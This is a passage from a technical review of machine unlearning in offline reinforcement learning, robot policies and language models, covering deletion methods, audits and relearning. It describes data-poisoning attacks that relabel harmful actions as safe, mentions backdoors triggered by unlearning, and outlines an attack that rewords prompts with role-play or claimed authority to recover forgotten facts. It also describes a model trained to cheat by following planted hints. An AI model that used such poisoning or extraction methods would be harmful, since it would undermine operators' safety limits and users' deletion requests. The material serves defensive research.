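The gap matters less when the deleted data is poisoned. In one test, Gong and colleagues corrupted the recorded actions in some trajectories, which cut returns by 37% for Hopper, 7% for Half-Cheetah and 19% for Walker2D. After TrajDeleter, returns were within 5% of what agents trained on clean data achieved.

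*Safe-RULE* (Jiang, Zhu and Kong, 2026) extends the approach to agents that must also stay within a safety limit. Such an agent earns rewards but also incurs a cost when it does something dangerous, and its expected total cost must not exceed a threshold κ, which is 10 in the experiments. An attacker adds trajectories that show harmful behaviour but record a cost of zero, so the agent learns to treat that behaviour as safe.

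Safe-RULE assumes that the operator has already identified the poisoned trajectories. With Q_r for estimated reward and Q_c for estimated cost, it looks for a policy that maximises

E[Q_r(s, a)] on the clean data,

subject to E[Q_c(s, a)] ≤ κ on the clean data

and E[Q_c(s, a)] > κ on the poisoned data.

The last condition makes this suppression, because it requires the agent to treat the poisoned actions as too dangerous regardless of how an agent trained only on clean data would treat them.

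Over 5,000 steps, the algorithm trains as usual on the clean data. On the poisoned data, it lowers the reward estimates and pushes the cost estimates above 10.5, slightly over the limit. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the remaining training loss on the cost estimates is ε, at most a fraction ε/0.5 of the poisoned actions still count as safe under the agent's estimates. But if the estimates are exactly 10.5, the loss is about 0.69 and the bound exceeds 100%, so the bound is informative only when the estimates are well above 10.5. Even then, it covers only the agent's estimates, not the robot's behaviour.

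In poisoned states, the policy's training objective favours actions with a high estimated cost and a low estimated reward. Jiang and colleagues say that this moves the policy away from the poisoned data. On its own, however, this part of the objective would teach the agent to act dangerously in those states, perhaps even by repeating the poisoned action, which now has a high estimated cost. The harm is limited because this part's weight starts at only 0.1 and falls once the estimated cost passes 10.5.

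The researchers tested Safe-RULE on four simulated tasks (PointGoal, CarCircle, AntVelocity and PointPush). They used four learning algorithms and three attacks, with 5% or 15% of the data poisoned, for 96 settings in total. In the most dramatic case, the cost in AntVelocity fell from 520.3 to 2.3, while the reward fell only from 2,738 to 2,535. In one CarCircle test, the cost fell from 94.1 to 38.3, which was still nearly four times the limit. For one of the algorithms, unlearning took 3% to 4% as long as retraining.

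Jiang and colleagues also ran TrajDeleter on the same attacks, using both the original and a version they adapted to account for cost. The table shows the number of settings in which each agent's cost was 10 or less.

| Agent | Settings within the cost limit, out of 96 |
|---|---|
| Poisoned, before unlearning | 19 |
| After TrajDeleter | 58 |
| After TrajDeleter adapted for cost | 69 |
| After Safe-RULE | 65 |

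Of the 19 poisoned agents within the limit, 15 earned a negative reward, so they were safe but useless. Jiang and colleagues conclude that Safe-RULE performs better than both versions of TrajDeleter. The adapted version was slightly safer by this count, but Safe-RULE earned a higher reward than it did in 66 settings. These comparisons are rough because the tables don't include the spread between runs, and several PointGoal results for Safe-RULE and the original TrajDeleter are identical in both cost and reward.

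Suppression may be enough here because the operator wants a robot that stays within the limit. Anyone can check that by running the robot and adding up its costs, without a retrained agent for comparison. If the costs stay low, any traces of the attacker's data that remain in the parameters do little harm, and the attacker has no claim to have that data erased.

One of the experiments supports this view. Jiang and colleagues argue that the value networks must unlearn too, since they would otherwise lead the policy back to the poisoned behaviour. Yet when they changed only the policy and left the value networks corrupted, the cost was lower in eight of 16 comparisons and higher in seven. Unlearning in the value networks mostly helped the agent earn more reward.

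An operator who relies on suppression still has to test the robot in the situations where the poisoned behaviour would appear. That was easy in these experiments because the attacks raised costs or lowered rewards in ordinary runs. The same tests could miss a backdoor, which stays inactive until a particular trigger appears. *UBA-ORL* (2026) describes backdoors in offline agents that are triggered by unlearning itself.

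## TOUR: testing whether deletion worked

Gong and colleagues had to build their own test for TrajDeleter. In July 2026, Pan and colleagues published TOUR ("Trajectory-level memOrization and Unlearning in offline RL"), a benchmark that others can use too. It compares deletion methods on the same data, with the same controls and attacks.

The benchmark addresses a problem with membership scores. A membership attack scores each trajectory, and a higher score means that the agent more probably trained on it. The scores of deleted trajectories usually fall after a deletion, and Pan and colleagues point out three possible explanations. The trajectories' influence may be gone, it may remain in a form that a different attack would detect, or the policy may have collapsed. A collapse can lower the scores because a common score is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded actions. A collapsed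 policy that acts at random gives a low probability to most recorded actions, including those in trajectories that were not deleted.

An experiment with image classifiers shows how misleading such a collapse can be. In *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent to make a classifier forget 5,000 randomly chosen training images. Accuracy on those images fell to 20%, but it also fell to about 20% on the retained images and on new ones. A classifier retrained without the 5,000 images still recognised 95% of them.

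### What each control prevents

TOUR splits the data by whole trajectories. Suppose a robot records 1,000 steps in one run, and an evaluator puts every tenth step in the forget set. Step 20 is then deleted, but steps 19 and 21 stay in the retain set, and the robot's position hardly changes between them. An agent retrained without step 20 would still learn how to act there, so a membership test could find traces of a step the agent had never trained on. Keeping each run together prevents this and fits the usual request, since people withdraw whole runs. It also gives a membership inference attack more data to use. *ORL-AUDITOR*, which presents the first tool to audit offline reinforcement learning data trajectory by trajectory, reports that ordinary membership inference works poorly in this setting, partly because trained agents behave so differently from one another. The tool uses cumulative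 rewards instead.

The benchmark's second control is a set of matched non-members, trajectories that resemble the deleted ones but were never in the training data. Evaluators often summarise an attack by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen deleted trajectory gets a higher membership score than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. The AUC is hard to interpret if the two groups differ in other ways. For example, if the deleted trips came from a skilled driver and the non-members from a learner, an agent trained mostly on skilled driving predicts the skilled driver's actions better even on trips it has never seen. The AUC is then high whether or not the agent remembers the deleted trips. If the non-members are more predictable, the AUC can be 0.5 even when the agent remembers the deleted trips.

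Wu and colleagues prove that if the forget set is a random sample of the data, a retrained model performs on it, on average, exactly as it does on new data from the same source. The retrained model's AUC should therefore be about 0.5, and in one of their tests it was 0.496. The proof requires independent examples. Consecutive steps in a run are not independent, but whole runs recorded with a fixed policy can be, which is another reason to split by trajectory.

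Real deletion requests are seldom random. For example, one customer's trips may all come from the same city, and there may be no perfectly matched non-members. The retrained agent's AUC can then be well above or below 0.5, and an evaluator has to retrain to measure it. TOUR therefore includes retrained references as well as matched non-members.

A deletion can also damage the agent, so the benchmark uses anchors for retained performance, which are reference levels for how well the agent should still do. TOUR's main experiments use D4RL, a widely used collection of recorded datasets. Researchers often convert D4RL returns to a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. CodeSOTA's *Offline RL* leaderboard lists scores of 44.0, 47.4 and 51.1 for three leading methods on HalfCheetah data from a mediocre policy. An agent trained on that data that scores 45 after a deletion has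 probably lost little, although it is far below 100, but the same score would be a large loss for an agent trained on expert data. The sensible anchor is therefore the score of an original or retrained agent on the same dataset.

Good performance does not show that anything was deleted, either. In Wu and colleagues' study, one method left a classifier with 94.5% accuracy on new images, slightly above that of the retrained classifier. But the first classifier still recognised 100% of the deleted images, compared with 94.6% for the retrained one.

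### An invented example of overshooting

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the membership AUC is 0.80 before a deletion and 0.55 afterwards, and that an agent retrained without the deleted data scores 0.62. The edit has overshot, because the test now detects less sign of the deleted trajectories in the edited agent than in one that never trained on them. A lower AUC is therefore not always better, and the edited agent's score should be compared with the retrained agent's.

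Wu and colleagues measure the distance from retraining instead, whichever side of it a model is on. For a set of measurements M₁ to M_K with weights w₁ to w_K, the distance is

Σ w_k |M_k(edited model) − M_k(retrained model)|.

With AUC as the only measurement, the agent's distance from the reference is |0.80 − 0.62| = 0.18 before the deletion and |0.55 − 0.62| = 0.07 after it. The deletion brought the agent closer to the reference, even though it pushed the AUC below the reference value. If it had continued until the AUC was 0.44, the agent would have been as far from the reference as when it started.

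Whether a distance of 0.07 matters again depends on the spread among retrained agents. If five agents retrained with different random seeds had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.70, an edited agent at 0.55 would fall within that spread. If all five fell between 0.61 and 0.63, the edited agent would clearly have overshot.

Overshooting can also reveal a deletion, as poor performance in a withdrawn maze would. In a Stanford project, Mou tested 258 language models after unlearning with four methods, and used the traces left by unlearning to identify the forgotten examples with up to 99% accuracy. Even an AUC of exactly 0.62 could hide such traces, because it is an average over pairs. For example, an edit might push half of the deleted trajectories far below their proper scores and leave the other half unchanged.

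### Why one attack is not enough

Pan and colleagues found that a single membership score based on likelihood can overstate how well a deletion worked. They found this by adding other kinds of attack, including ones that compare the agent with reference models, measure the error in its actions, examine its internal representations or use only a limited number of queries.

A likelihood score and an action error can disagree. Suppose an agent gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9 and two alternatives 0.05 each. After an edit, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The likelihood has fallen by more than half, so the trajectory looks much less familiar. But the recorded action is still the most probable, so an agent that always takes the most probable action behaves exactly as before.

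A model's internal representations can carry information that never reaches its output. *Suppression is not Deletion* tested methods for making code-writing language models unlearn outdated ways of using software libraries. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations could still tell the outdated patterns from the current ones. Inc. Russia reports that, in similar results from Anthropic, 14 of 23 unlearned models still gave correct answers a higher probability than wrong ones on most questions they had previously known. Neither result measures how much of the original training remains unless it is compared with a control model trained without the data, because a model can often learn the same distinction from other data.

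### Results on the robots and the maze

Pan and colleagues compared methods on D4RL's locomotion tasks, in which simulated robots learn to move, and ran exploratory tests on AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. Besides retraining and TrajDeleter, they tested fine-tuning, which continues training on the retain set, and gradient ascent followed by refitting, which pushes the agent away from the deleted trajectories and then repairs it with ordinary training.

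The balance between privacy and performance depended on the environment. Retraining and fine-tuning often preserved performance better than gradient ascent with refitting. TrajDeleter was a useful baseline, but it was not consistently stronger than the other methods under the same audit. Gong and colleagues obtained much stronger results for it with TrajAuditor, which compares the edited agent only with agents that trained on the deleted data.

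The agent's good performance after fine-tuning is little evidence of deletion, because a method that barely changes the agent will also barely harm it. TrajAuditor often still detected the trajectories that fine-tuning was meant to delete.

Wu and colleagues' analysis suggests why gradient ascent is hard to repair. Let ρ be the share of the data to be deleted, ∇L_F the gradient of the average loss on the forget set, and H the curvature of the loss on the retain set. For a fully trained model, and a small enough change, retraining moves the parameters by approximately

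(ρ/(1 − ρ)) H⁻¹ ∇L_F.

We can check the formula by deleting the run that returned 10 from the data for the left/right agent, whose estimate for left is 9. With a loss of half the squared error, the gradient on the deleted return is 9 − 10 = −1 and the curvature is 1. The deletion removes a quarter of the data, so the formula gives a change of (0.25/0.75) × (−1) = −0.33. This moves the estimate to 8.67, exactly the value retraining would give.

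Gradient ascent also lowers the estimate at first, but it doesn't stop at 8.67. The gradient grows as the estimate moves away from 10, so the estimate falls faster and faster. In a network with many parameters, the direction is usually wrong too, because gradient ascent leaves out H⁻¹, which adjusts each part of the change according to how sharply it would raise the loss on the retained data. Refitting would bring the left/right agent back to 8.67 if it ran for long enough. But training a deep network can converge to many different solutions, and refitting may reach one that retraining would not.

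Calibrating TOUR requires the retraining that approximate unlearning is meant to avoid. Benchmark developers could retrain once and show which methods work, but this would help operators only if the results carried over to other data. Pan and colleagues found that results depend on the environment, which makes that doubtful. A reasonable compromise would be to retrain for an occasional sample of deletion requests as a spot check.

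Shared evaluation code can also introduce errors. On a second image dataset, Wu and colleagues found that the public code they were using trained a classifier on rescaled images but tested it on raw ones, which gave an accuracy of 12% instead of 58%. Testing an agent on raw observations after training it on rescaled ones could similarly make a working policy look damaged, or make a trajectory look forgotten when the agent still remembers it.

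### Recovering forgotten facts from language models

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft attacked language models that had passed the usual tests of forgetting. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors, and then used four methods to make it forget 40 questions and answers about two of them. Under plain questioning, three of the four resulting models were statistically very hard to distinguish from a model that had never trained on those two authors.

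A second language model then reworded the questions, for example by adding a role to play or a claim of authority, and tried again after each failed attempt. A third model judged how much of the correct answer each response gave away. Averaged over eight kinds of attack, the tests counted as successful 72.8% to 84.3% of the time, depending on the unlearning method, compared with 87.5% before any unlearning. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes this as a gap between looking forgotten and resisting recovery.

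The result is good evidence that plain questions are a weak test. It is less clear how much of the original knowledge survived, because Gupta and colleagues did not report the same attacks on a model that had never trained on the two authors. If such a model scored 20%, most of the recovered answers would have to come from memory, but if it scored 70%, most could be guesses. In one example, the unlearned model correctly names Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which a model could work out from the surname.

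The scoring may also be generous. A response counted as a success if the judge scored it above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each retry gave the model another chance to guess. A person who checked ten responses disagreed with the automatic verdict on three, two of which were plausible but false answers. But guessing probably doesn't explain all the leaks, because easily guessed answers should have leaked under every method, and the four methods tended to leak on different questions (correlations between −0.02 and 0.29).

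The researchers also translated the plain questions into seven languages and found leaks in only 2.95% of responses. This is weak evidence of forgetting, because they counted a leak only when a response shared enough wording with the reference answer. If the models replied in the language of the question, a correct answer in Arabic or Japanese would share almost no words with an English reference, and the measured leak rate for both languages was zero.

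### Recovery after further training

Another way to look for hidden knowledge is to train the model a little more and see what comes back. But the extra training may itself teach the model the answers. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) finds that many tests add information this way, which makes it hard to tell what the model already knew. To avoid this problem, Deeb and Roger (2024) trained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and asked about others that nobody could guess from the first group. Accuracy on these other facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

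Low recovery is harder to interpret. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports further training on unlearned versions of four language models. Sixteen versions regained more than five percentage points of accuracy, and unlearning had noticeably changed 14 of these without ruining them. Versions that unlearning had barely changed regained almost no accuracy because they had lost almost none. Three ruined versions of one model regained at most 1.2 points. An evaluator who looked only at recovery would have rated both the barely changed and the ruined versions well.

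An evaluator could run a similar test on an agent by training it again on half of a user's deleted trajectories and measuring how much better it predicts the user's actions in the other half. Even an agent that had never seen these trajectories would improve, because one user's trajectories resemble each other. The evaluator would therefore need to give the same extra training to an agent retrained without them and compare the gains. A much larger gain in the edited agent would suggest that the trajectories still influenced it after deletion.

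The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that no standard evaluation of language models reliably distinguishes suppression from forgetting. For agents, it helps to run every test on the original agent first, because passing a test is evidence of removal only if the original agent fails it. The left/right agent, for example, goes left whether or not it was trained on the deleted run, so the original agent would pass a test that compares actions even though nothing had been deleted.

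| Test | Claim it can support | What the evaluator needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Return in ordinary runs | Neither | A large drop reveals a damaged policy, but a normal return is compatible with full memory of the deleted data. |
| Action match, meaning how often the agent repeats the recorded actions | Suppression | A low match covers only the situations tested. A retrained agent might still repeat the actions. |
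| Membership score | Neither on its own | It becomes evidence of removal when several kinds of attack give about the same scores as they do for retrained agents. |
| Distance to the retrained reference | Approximate removal | The distance should be no larger than the usual distance between retrained agents, on measurements where the original agent was clearly further away. |
| Recovery after further training | Removal, if the agent still works and recovers no faster than a retrained one | Faster recovery suggests that the method only suppressed the behaviour. |

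## When retained data brings forgotten behaviour back

Operators often keep training an agent after a deletion, for example because it has collected new runs or because the deletion damaged a skill. This training can bring back the forgotten behaviour, even though it uses only data that nobody asked to delete, for two reasons. First, if a retained state looks much like a forgotten one to the agent, relearning an action in the retained state also teaches it in the forgotten one. Second, the agent may have collected some of the retained runs while it was still acting on what the forgotten runs had taught it.

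### How resemblance undoes an edit

A policy with only two parameters can show the effect of resemblance. Let θ be the parameters and φ a pair of numbers, called features, that describes a state. The policy's preference for a certain action is θ·φ = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂, and it takes that action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ·φ)).

The forgotten state has features (1, 0), a retained state has (0.8, 0.6), and θ starts at (2, 0). The preference for the action is 2 in the forgotten state and 1.6 in the retained one, so the policy takes the action 88% of the time in the first and 83% in the second.

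An engineer suppresses the action in the forgotten state by moving θ to (−1, 0), which lowers its probability there to 27%. This also causes an unwanted drop to 31% in the retained state. The engineer therefore trains the policy on the retained state until the preference there rises from −0.8 back to 1.6. Gradient training moves θ along the features of the state it trains on, which are (0.8, 0.6) for the retained state. Raising the preference by 2.4 therefore moves θ by 2.4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.92, 1.44), to (0.92, 1.44). The preference in the forgotten state is now 0.92, and the policy takes the action there about 72% of the time, although it has not trained on any forgotten data since the edit.

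Suppression lowered the preference in the forgotten state by 3, and the repair restored 1.92 of that, or 64%. The restored share is the square of the cosine similarity between the two states' features, which is 0.8 here. With a similarity of 0.5, the repair would have restored 25%, and with 0.95, about 90%.

The engineer can keep the forgotten behaviour from coming back by blocking any update along (1, 0). Training can then change only θ₂, which has to rise to 4 to restore the retained state, and the probability of the forgotten action stays at 27%.

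| Policy | θ | Action in forgotten state | Action in retained state | Distance from clean θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 0) | 88% | 83% | 1.2 |
| Suppressed | (−1, 0) | 27% | 31% | 2.5 |
| Suppressed, then repaired | (0.92, 1.44) | 72% | 83% | 0.6 |
| Repaired without updates along (1, 0) | (−1, 4) | 27% | 83% | 3.8 |
| Clean, trained only on the retained state | (1.28, 0.96) | 78% | 83% | 0 |

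The clean policy in the last row starts from (0, 0) and never trains on the forgotten state, yet it takes the action there 78% of the time because it generalises. By the standard of influence removal, the repair did no harm, because it brought the policy closer to the clean one than it was before the deletion. Barring updates left the policy furthest from the clean one, so the barred version suits an operator who wants the action gone but not one who has to honour a deletion request.

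In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for logistic regression. When the forget and retain sets are correlated, pushing the model away from the forget set can leave it further from a retrained model than doing nothing would.

Resemblance between states can also spoil an edit that seems perfect at first. Suppose the engineer had stopped at θ = (1.28, 0), where the forgotten action has the same probability as under the clean policy, 78%. A test straight after the edit would have found a match. But the edit would also have lowered the preference in the retained state to 1.02, and repairing that through ordinary training would have raised the forgotten action's probability to 85%. The same training would not change the clean policy, which already has the right preference in the retained state.

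### Resemblance in larger models

*When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) reports this pattern in knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples such as "Paris, capital of, France". The models represent each entity by a row of numbers shared by all facts about that entity. To make a model forget a fact, an unlearning method changes the rows of the fact's two entities, which damages other facts about them. Later training on true facts repairs the damage by changing the rows back, which also brings back the forgotten fact.

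A retrained model also recovers some of the forgotten facts by inferring them from related ones. Fazel and colleagues therefore gave the edited and retrained models the same further training and counted only the edited model's extra recovery. Immediately after the deletion, a model edited with GraphDPO, an existing method, ranked the forgotten facts nearly as low as a retrained model did. In the worst case of further training, its extra recovery was 76% of the original gap between the full model and the retrained one.

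The same thing happens in language models. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent to make a model with about a billion parameters forget some of the invented authors in TOFU, then fine-tuned it on retained authors only. The model's general usefulness score rose from 0.199 to 0.598, about the level of a retrained model. Its extraction strength, a measure of how readily it reproduces the forgotten text, rose from 0.086 to 0.284. The same fine-tuning left the retrained model's extraction strength almost unchanged, at 0.063. As with the two-feature policy, the training that repaired the damaged abilities also brought back forgotten text.

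It is hard to predict which retained data will bring forgotten behaviour back. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget the full names of certain TOFU authors, then fine-tuned it on either other facts about those authors or the full names of different authors. Training on the different authors' names brought the forgotten names back more readily, although that data never mentioned the forgotten authors. After unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the other facts recovered none of the names even when it ran for a long time, while training on the different authors' names recovered them within a few updates.

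The forgotten answers returned because training on questions with the same wording moved the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the forgotten questions would have. Questions on the same topic did not have this effect. Gradient ascent had suppressed the stock phrasing of the answers ("The full name of the author is…") more than the names themselves. When the researchers reworded the forgotten questions in many ways before unlearning, the names did not return after 50 unlearning steps. For a robot, the equivalent of shared wording might be a shared arm movement, so runs with a different object in a different room could revive a forgotten grasp, though nobody in these studies tested this.

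### Ways to stop the return

Barring updates along the forgotten direction is a form of projection, which removes one component from a change in the parameters. An engineer can also project the original edit so that it does not affect the retained state, which leaves later training nothing to correct. In the two-feature policy, this means moving θ at right angles to (0.8, 0.6). Lowering the forgotten preference from 2 to −1 then takes θ to (−1, 4), the same point that barring later updates along the forgotten direction produced.

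Either way, the large second parameter affects other states. In a state with features (0, 1), the original policy takes the action 50% of the time, the clean policy 72%, and the policy after projection 98%.

Projection may also make it impossible to restore the retained behaviour. Suppose there is a second retained state with features (0.8, −0.6), where the preference is also 1.6. Restoring both retained states requires θ = (2, 0), which returns the forgotten action to 88%. If the engineer holds θ₁ at −1, raising the preference in one retained state lowers it in the other, and at best both stay at 31%. A policy trained only on the two retained states would also end at (2, 0). Since the retained data alone would produce the same policy, only a decision to suppress the forgotten action could justify removing it.

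How much of an edit survives depends on how long the later training lasts. Fazel and colleagues show that, in a linear approximation, the surviving share of an edit in a given direction is

s/(λ + s),

where λ measures how strongly that direction affects the retained data and s shrinks as training gets longer. In the two-feature policy λ is 1 along (0.8, 0.6). With s = 1, half of the damage in the retained state remains and the forgotten action returns to 49%. Training ten times as long gives s = 0.1 and 68%, close to the final 72%.

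Kernel-Anticipated Unlearning predicts how later training will move the parameters and chooses an edit that should still work afterwards. In a comparison that changed only the forgetting objective, plain forgetting had an extra recovery of 0.0250, projection 0.0158 and Kernel-Anticipated Unlearning 0.0111, on a scale where 1 means that every forgotten fact ranks first. Projection prevented a little over a third of the extra recovery seen with plain forgetting. It did not prevent more partly because later training includes new facts, which can move the parameters in directions that the old retained data did not use.

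Chen and colleagues instead delete the weights that matter much more to the forgotten text than to the retained text. In a linear layer, the gradient of a weight is proportional to the signal arriving at it. If retained text produces almost no signal there, training on that text cannot restore the weight. After fine-tuning on retained data, extraction strength rose only from 0.055 to 0.079. But the method reduced the usefulness score to 0.384, and fine-tuning raised it only to 0.464, compared with 0.596 for the retrained model.

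A different approach trains the model to recover when it starts to misbehave. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, first taught models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. Their method, PEARL, saves some of the cheating answers, cuts them off at random points and has the model continue from there. Reinforcement learning then rewards continuations that reach the correct answer. The model therefore practises in situations it would rarely reach once it had mostly stopped cheating.

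In a 20-billion-parameter model, PEARL reduced cheating from 70.3% to 2.0% of the questions that the model could answer without a hint. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers reduced it to 5.9%, and gradient ascent to 44.7%. The model had followed the hints 26.1% of the time before it was taught to cheat, so 2.0% is a good result for suppression, far below what removing the cheating data would have achieved. The researchers then trained the models further, either on the original cheating data or on unrelated reasoning problems. In most settings the behaviour returned least after PEARL, but when a smaller model was retrained on a large amount of cheating data, it returned less after ordinary fine-tuning.

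### Runs that descend from deleted data

Retained data can bring back forgotten behaviour because it resembles the removed data, which can happen in any fixed dataset, or because it descends from the removed data, which requires an agent that collects its own. Suppose a household robot learns to lift cups by the handle from one person's demonstrations, then records 1,000 successful runs using the same grip and adds them to its training data. When she withdraws her demonstrations, the 1,000 runs stay because none of them is a recording of her. A robot retrained on those runs learns the handle grip again. Only collecting new runs, with a robot that never learned from her demonstrations, would show what it would have done without her.

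*When Unlearning Fails* (Ding, Huang and Dong, 2026) studies this problem in a simulated network of robots. Five clients share one policy through a central server, which averages their parameter updates without receiving their recordings. The robots perform the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal, a benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. The study uses two policies, MiniVLA (one billion parameters) and π₀ (three billion). Both turn images and instructions into movements, and training changes only small add-ons called adapters.

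Each client starts with human demonstrations. In every round it runs the current policy, adds the runs that pass a success check to its dataset, and trains on that dataset. This is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense, because the policy imitates successful runs and does not follow a reward gradient. But the success check acts much like a reward of 1 or 0, and successful runs are kept even if they use a forgotten behaviour.

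After five rounds, a deletion request names either one client's trajectories or all the trajectories of one task. The researchers then follow the network for eight more rounds and compare it with a clean network that never trained on the deleted data or on anything collected by a policy trained on it. An operator of real robots could not build this clean network, because they cannot redo the past runs without the deleted data.

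### Suppressing the behaviour and quarantining later runs

Their method, MUTE, first changes the policy by minimising

forget loss on the deleted data + λ × retain loss on the remaining data.

The forget loss follows negative preference optimization, which is gentler than gradient ascent. Let r be the current probability of a forgotten action divided by its probability before the deletion. The loss is (2/b) log(1 + r^b), where b is a constant. It pushes the probability down with a strength proportional to 2r^b/(1 + r^b). At the start, r is 1 and the push is as strong as in gradient ascent. With b = 1, it has dropped to 18% of that strength when the action is a tenth as likely as before. Gradient ascent doesn't weaken in this way, and Ding and colleagues say that it breaks the retained behaviour first.

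Projection then protects the edit from later training. The client that holds the deleted data finds the main directions of the forget loss's gradient, which form the columns of a matrix V. From then on, every client replaces each parameter update Δθ with

(I − VVᵀ)Δθ,

which removes the part of the update that lies along those directions. In the two-feature policy, V is (1, 0). Projecting the first repair of (1.92, 1.44) leaves (0, 1.44), which brings the action in the retained state back only to 52%. It takes further rounds to reach 83%, so projection can slow the recovery of retained skills even where it does not prevent it.

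The third component deals with descent. The server keeps a ledger of which policy version each client used, which clients took part in each round and how much their updates counted. After a request, it estimates the influence γ of the deleted data on each version. This starts at 1 when the data enters training and then follows

γ[t + 1] = (1 − β[t]) γ[t] + β[t] × (average influence in the clients' training data),

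where β[t] is the relative size of the round's update. A run collected by version t gets a score of 0.6 × γ[t]. Clients quarantine runs that score 0.15 or more, which means that they keep the recordings but stop training on them. Runs between 0.05 and 0.15 get less weight.

These thresholds are strict. The first affected version has γ = 1, so its runs score 0.6. Suppose β is 0.2 and all later training data is clean. The score then falls by a fifth each round and takes seven rounds to drop below 0.15. If a deletion request arrives after five rounds, everything collected since the deleted data entered training goes into quarantine.

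Ding and colleagues say that clients release a run once its score drops below the threshold. But in their formula, the score depends only on which version collected the run. Since that never changes, it is unclear how the score could drop.

The server also schedules deletion, quarantine and checks so that the estimated influence shrinks over time. It uses a matrix to describe how one round changes every client's influence, and requires every eigenvalue of that matrix to have an absolute value below 1. This guarantees that the ledger's estimates decay, but the behaviour may not decay if the estimates are poor.

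### What came back

Two measures track the result. Membership leakage is the AUC of a membership test based on each example's loss. The returning share is

(1/K) Σ (success at the deleted behaviour, t rounds after the request)/(success before the request),

averaged over the K = 8 rounds that follow. It is 0 if the behaviour never appears again and 1 if it appears as often as before. In spite of its name in the paper, "influence regeneration rate", it cannot distinguish a behaviour that returned from one that never left. A network that keeps half of its earlier success throughout scores 0.5, and so does one that loses the behaviour for four rounds and then fully regains it.

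The table gives the averages over five random seeds. "Best other" is the lowest returning share among five recent unlearning methods.

| Policy and request | Returning share: retraining | Best other | MUTE | Clean network | Leakage: MUTE | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA, trajectories | 0.931 | 0.844 | 0.317 | 0.623 | 0.659 | 0.322 |
| MiniVLA, client | 0.802 | 0.702 | 0.118 | 0.160 | 0.517 | 0.426 |
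| MiniVLA, task | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.606 | 0.315 |
| π₀, trajectories | 0.645 | 0.466 | 0.401 | 0.443 | 0.632 | 0.459 |
| π₀, client | 0.619 | 0.550 | 0.150 | 0.177 | 0.582 | 0.476 |
| π₀, task | 0.810 | 0.587 | 0.068 | 0.105 | 0.642 | 0.538 |

In every row, the network retrained on the retained data showed much more of the behaviour than the clean network did, so the retained data passed on a good deal of the deleted data's influence. Liu and colleagues had found that newly collected data had almost no effect on two simulated robots, but they followed the effect for only two rounds.

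Ding and colleagues treat a lower returning share as better and 0 as ideal. This hides an overshoot by MUTE for trajectory requests on MiniVLA. The clean network had a share of 0.623, presumably because other demonstrations of the same tasks taught it much the same behaviour. Retraining ended 0.31 above that share and MUTE 0.31 below it, so by this measure MUTE was no closer than retraining to a network without the deleted data. In the other five rows, MUTE came within 0.05 of the clean network.

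MUTE's leakage was higher than the clean network's in all six rows. For trajectory requests on MiniVLA, it was 0.659 against 0.322. The edited network reproduced the deleted behaviour less than a clean one would but fitted the deleted examples better, which is consistent with suppression. This may be because a single bad grasp makes a robot fail a task, while the loss averaged over the whole run can stay low. *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* reports a similar result on a real robot arm, where one edit restored success in 18 of 20 trials but a membership test still identified the removed demonstrations perfectly.

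The paper's target for leakage, 0.5, is also questionable, because the clean network scored only 0.315 to 0.426 on MiniVLA.

When MiniVLA was retrained after a request to delete a task, its leakage was 0.295, about the same as the clean network's 0.315, but the deleted behaviour returned completely. The membership test measures only traces of the deleted recordings. Retraining had removed those traces, but the network relearned the skill from other recordings.

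### Why quarantine worked

To check that the later runs were responsible, the researchers retrained the network with only 20% of the runs that the deleted data had shaped. The returning share for task requests was still 0.989. When they instead used runs that the clean network had made from the same states, the share stayed at zero. This is strong evidence for descent, since only the policy that made the runs differed. Because 20% of the affected runs was enough to bring the behaviour back, removing most of them may achieve very little.

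The paper defines a task request as covering all trajectories of the task, so it is surprising that the behaviour returns completely. The retained runs probably include later attempts at the task that the request missed. If so, deleting those attempts too would be simpler than tracing influence through a ledger.

Ranking runs by the ledger's score identified the affected ones barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.51. Every run collected by the same policy version gets the same score, whether or not it is related to the deleted behaviour. Ranking by a likelihood ratio calculated separately for each run gave an AUC of 0.80.

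Quarantine worked anyway, because it removed nearly all the data collected since the forgotten data entered training. Without quarantine, the returning share rose to 0.78 for trajectory requests, 0.67 for client requests and 0.68 for task requests. Negative preference optimization alone gave 0.88, 0.69 and 0.99, respectively. The ablations do not isolate projection, but projection and the remaining parts of the method together can account for only a modest improvement on trajectory and client requests. Raising the quarantine threshold from 0.15 to 0.45, which lets more runs through, increased the share for trajectory requests to 0.84.

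Discarding so much experience lowers performance on the retained tasks. After client requests on MiniVLA, the network treated with MUTE completed 40.5% of these tasks, the clean network 49.3% and the retrained network 56.2%. The retrained network did better partly because it learned from runs that the deleted data had helped to produce.

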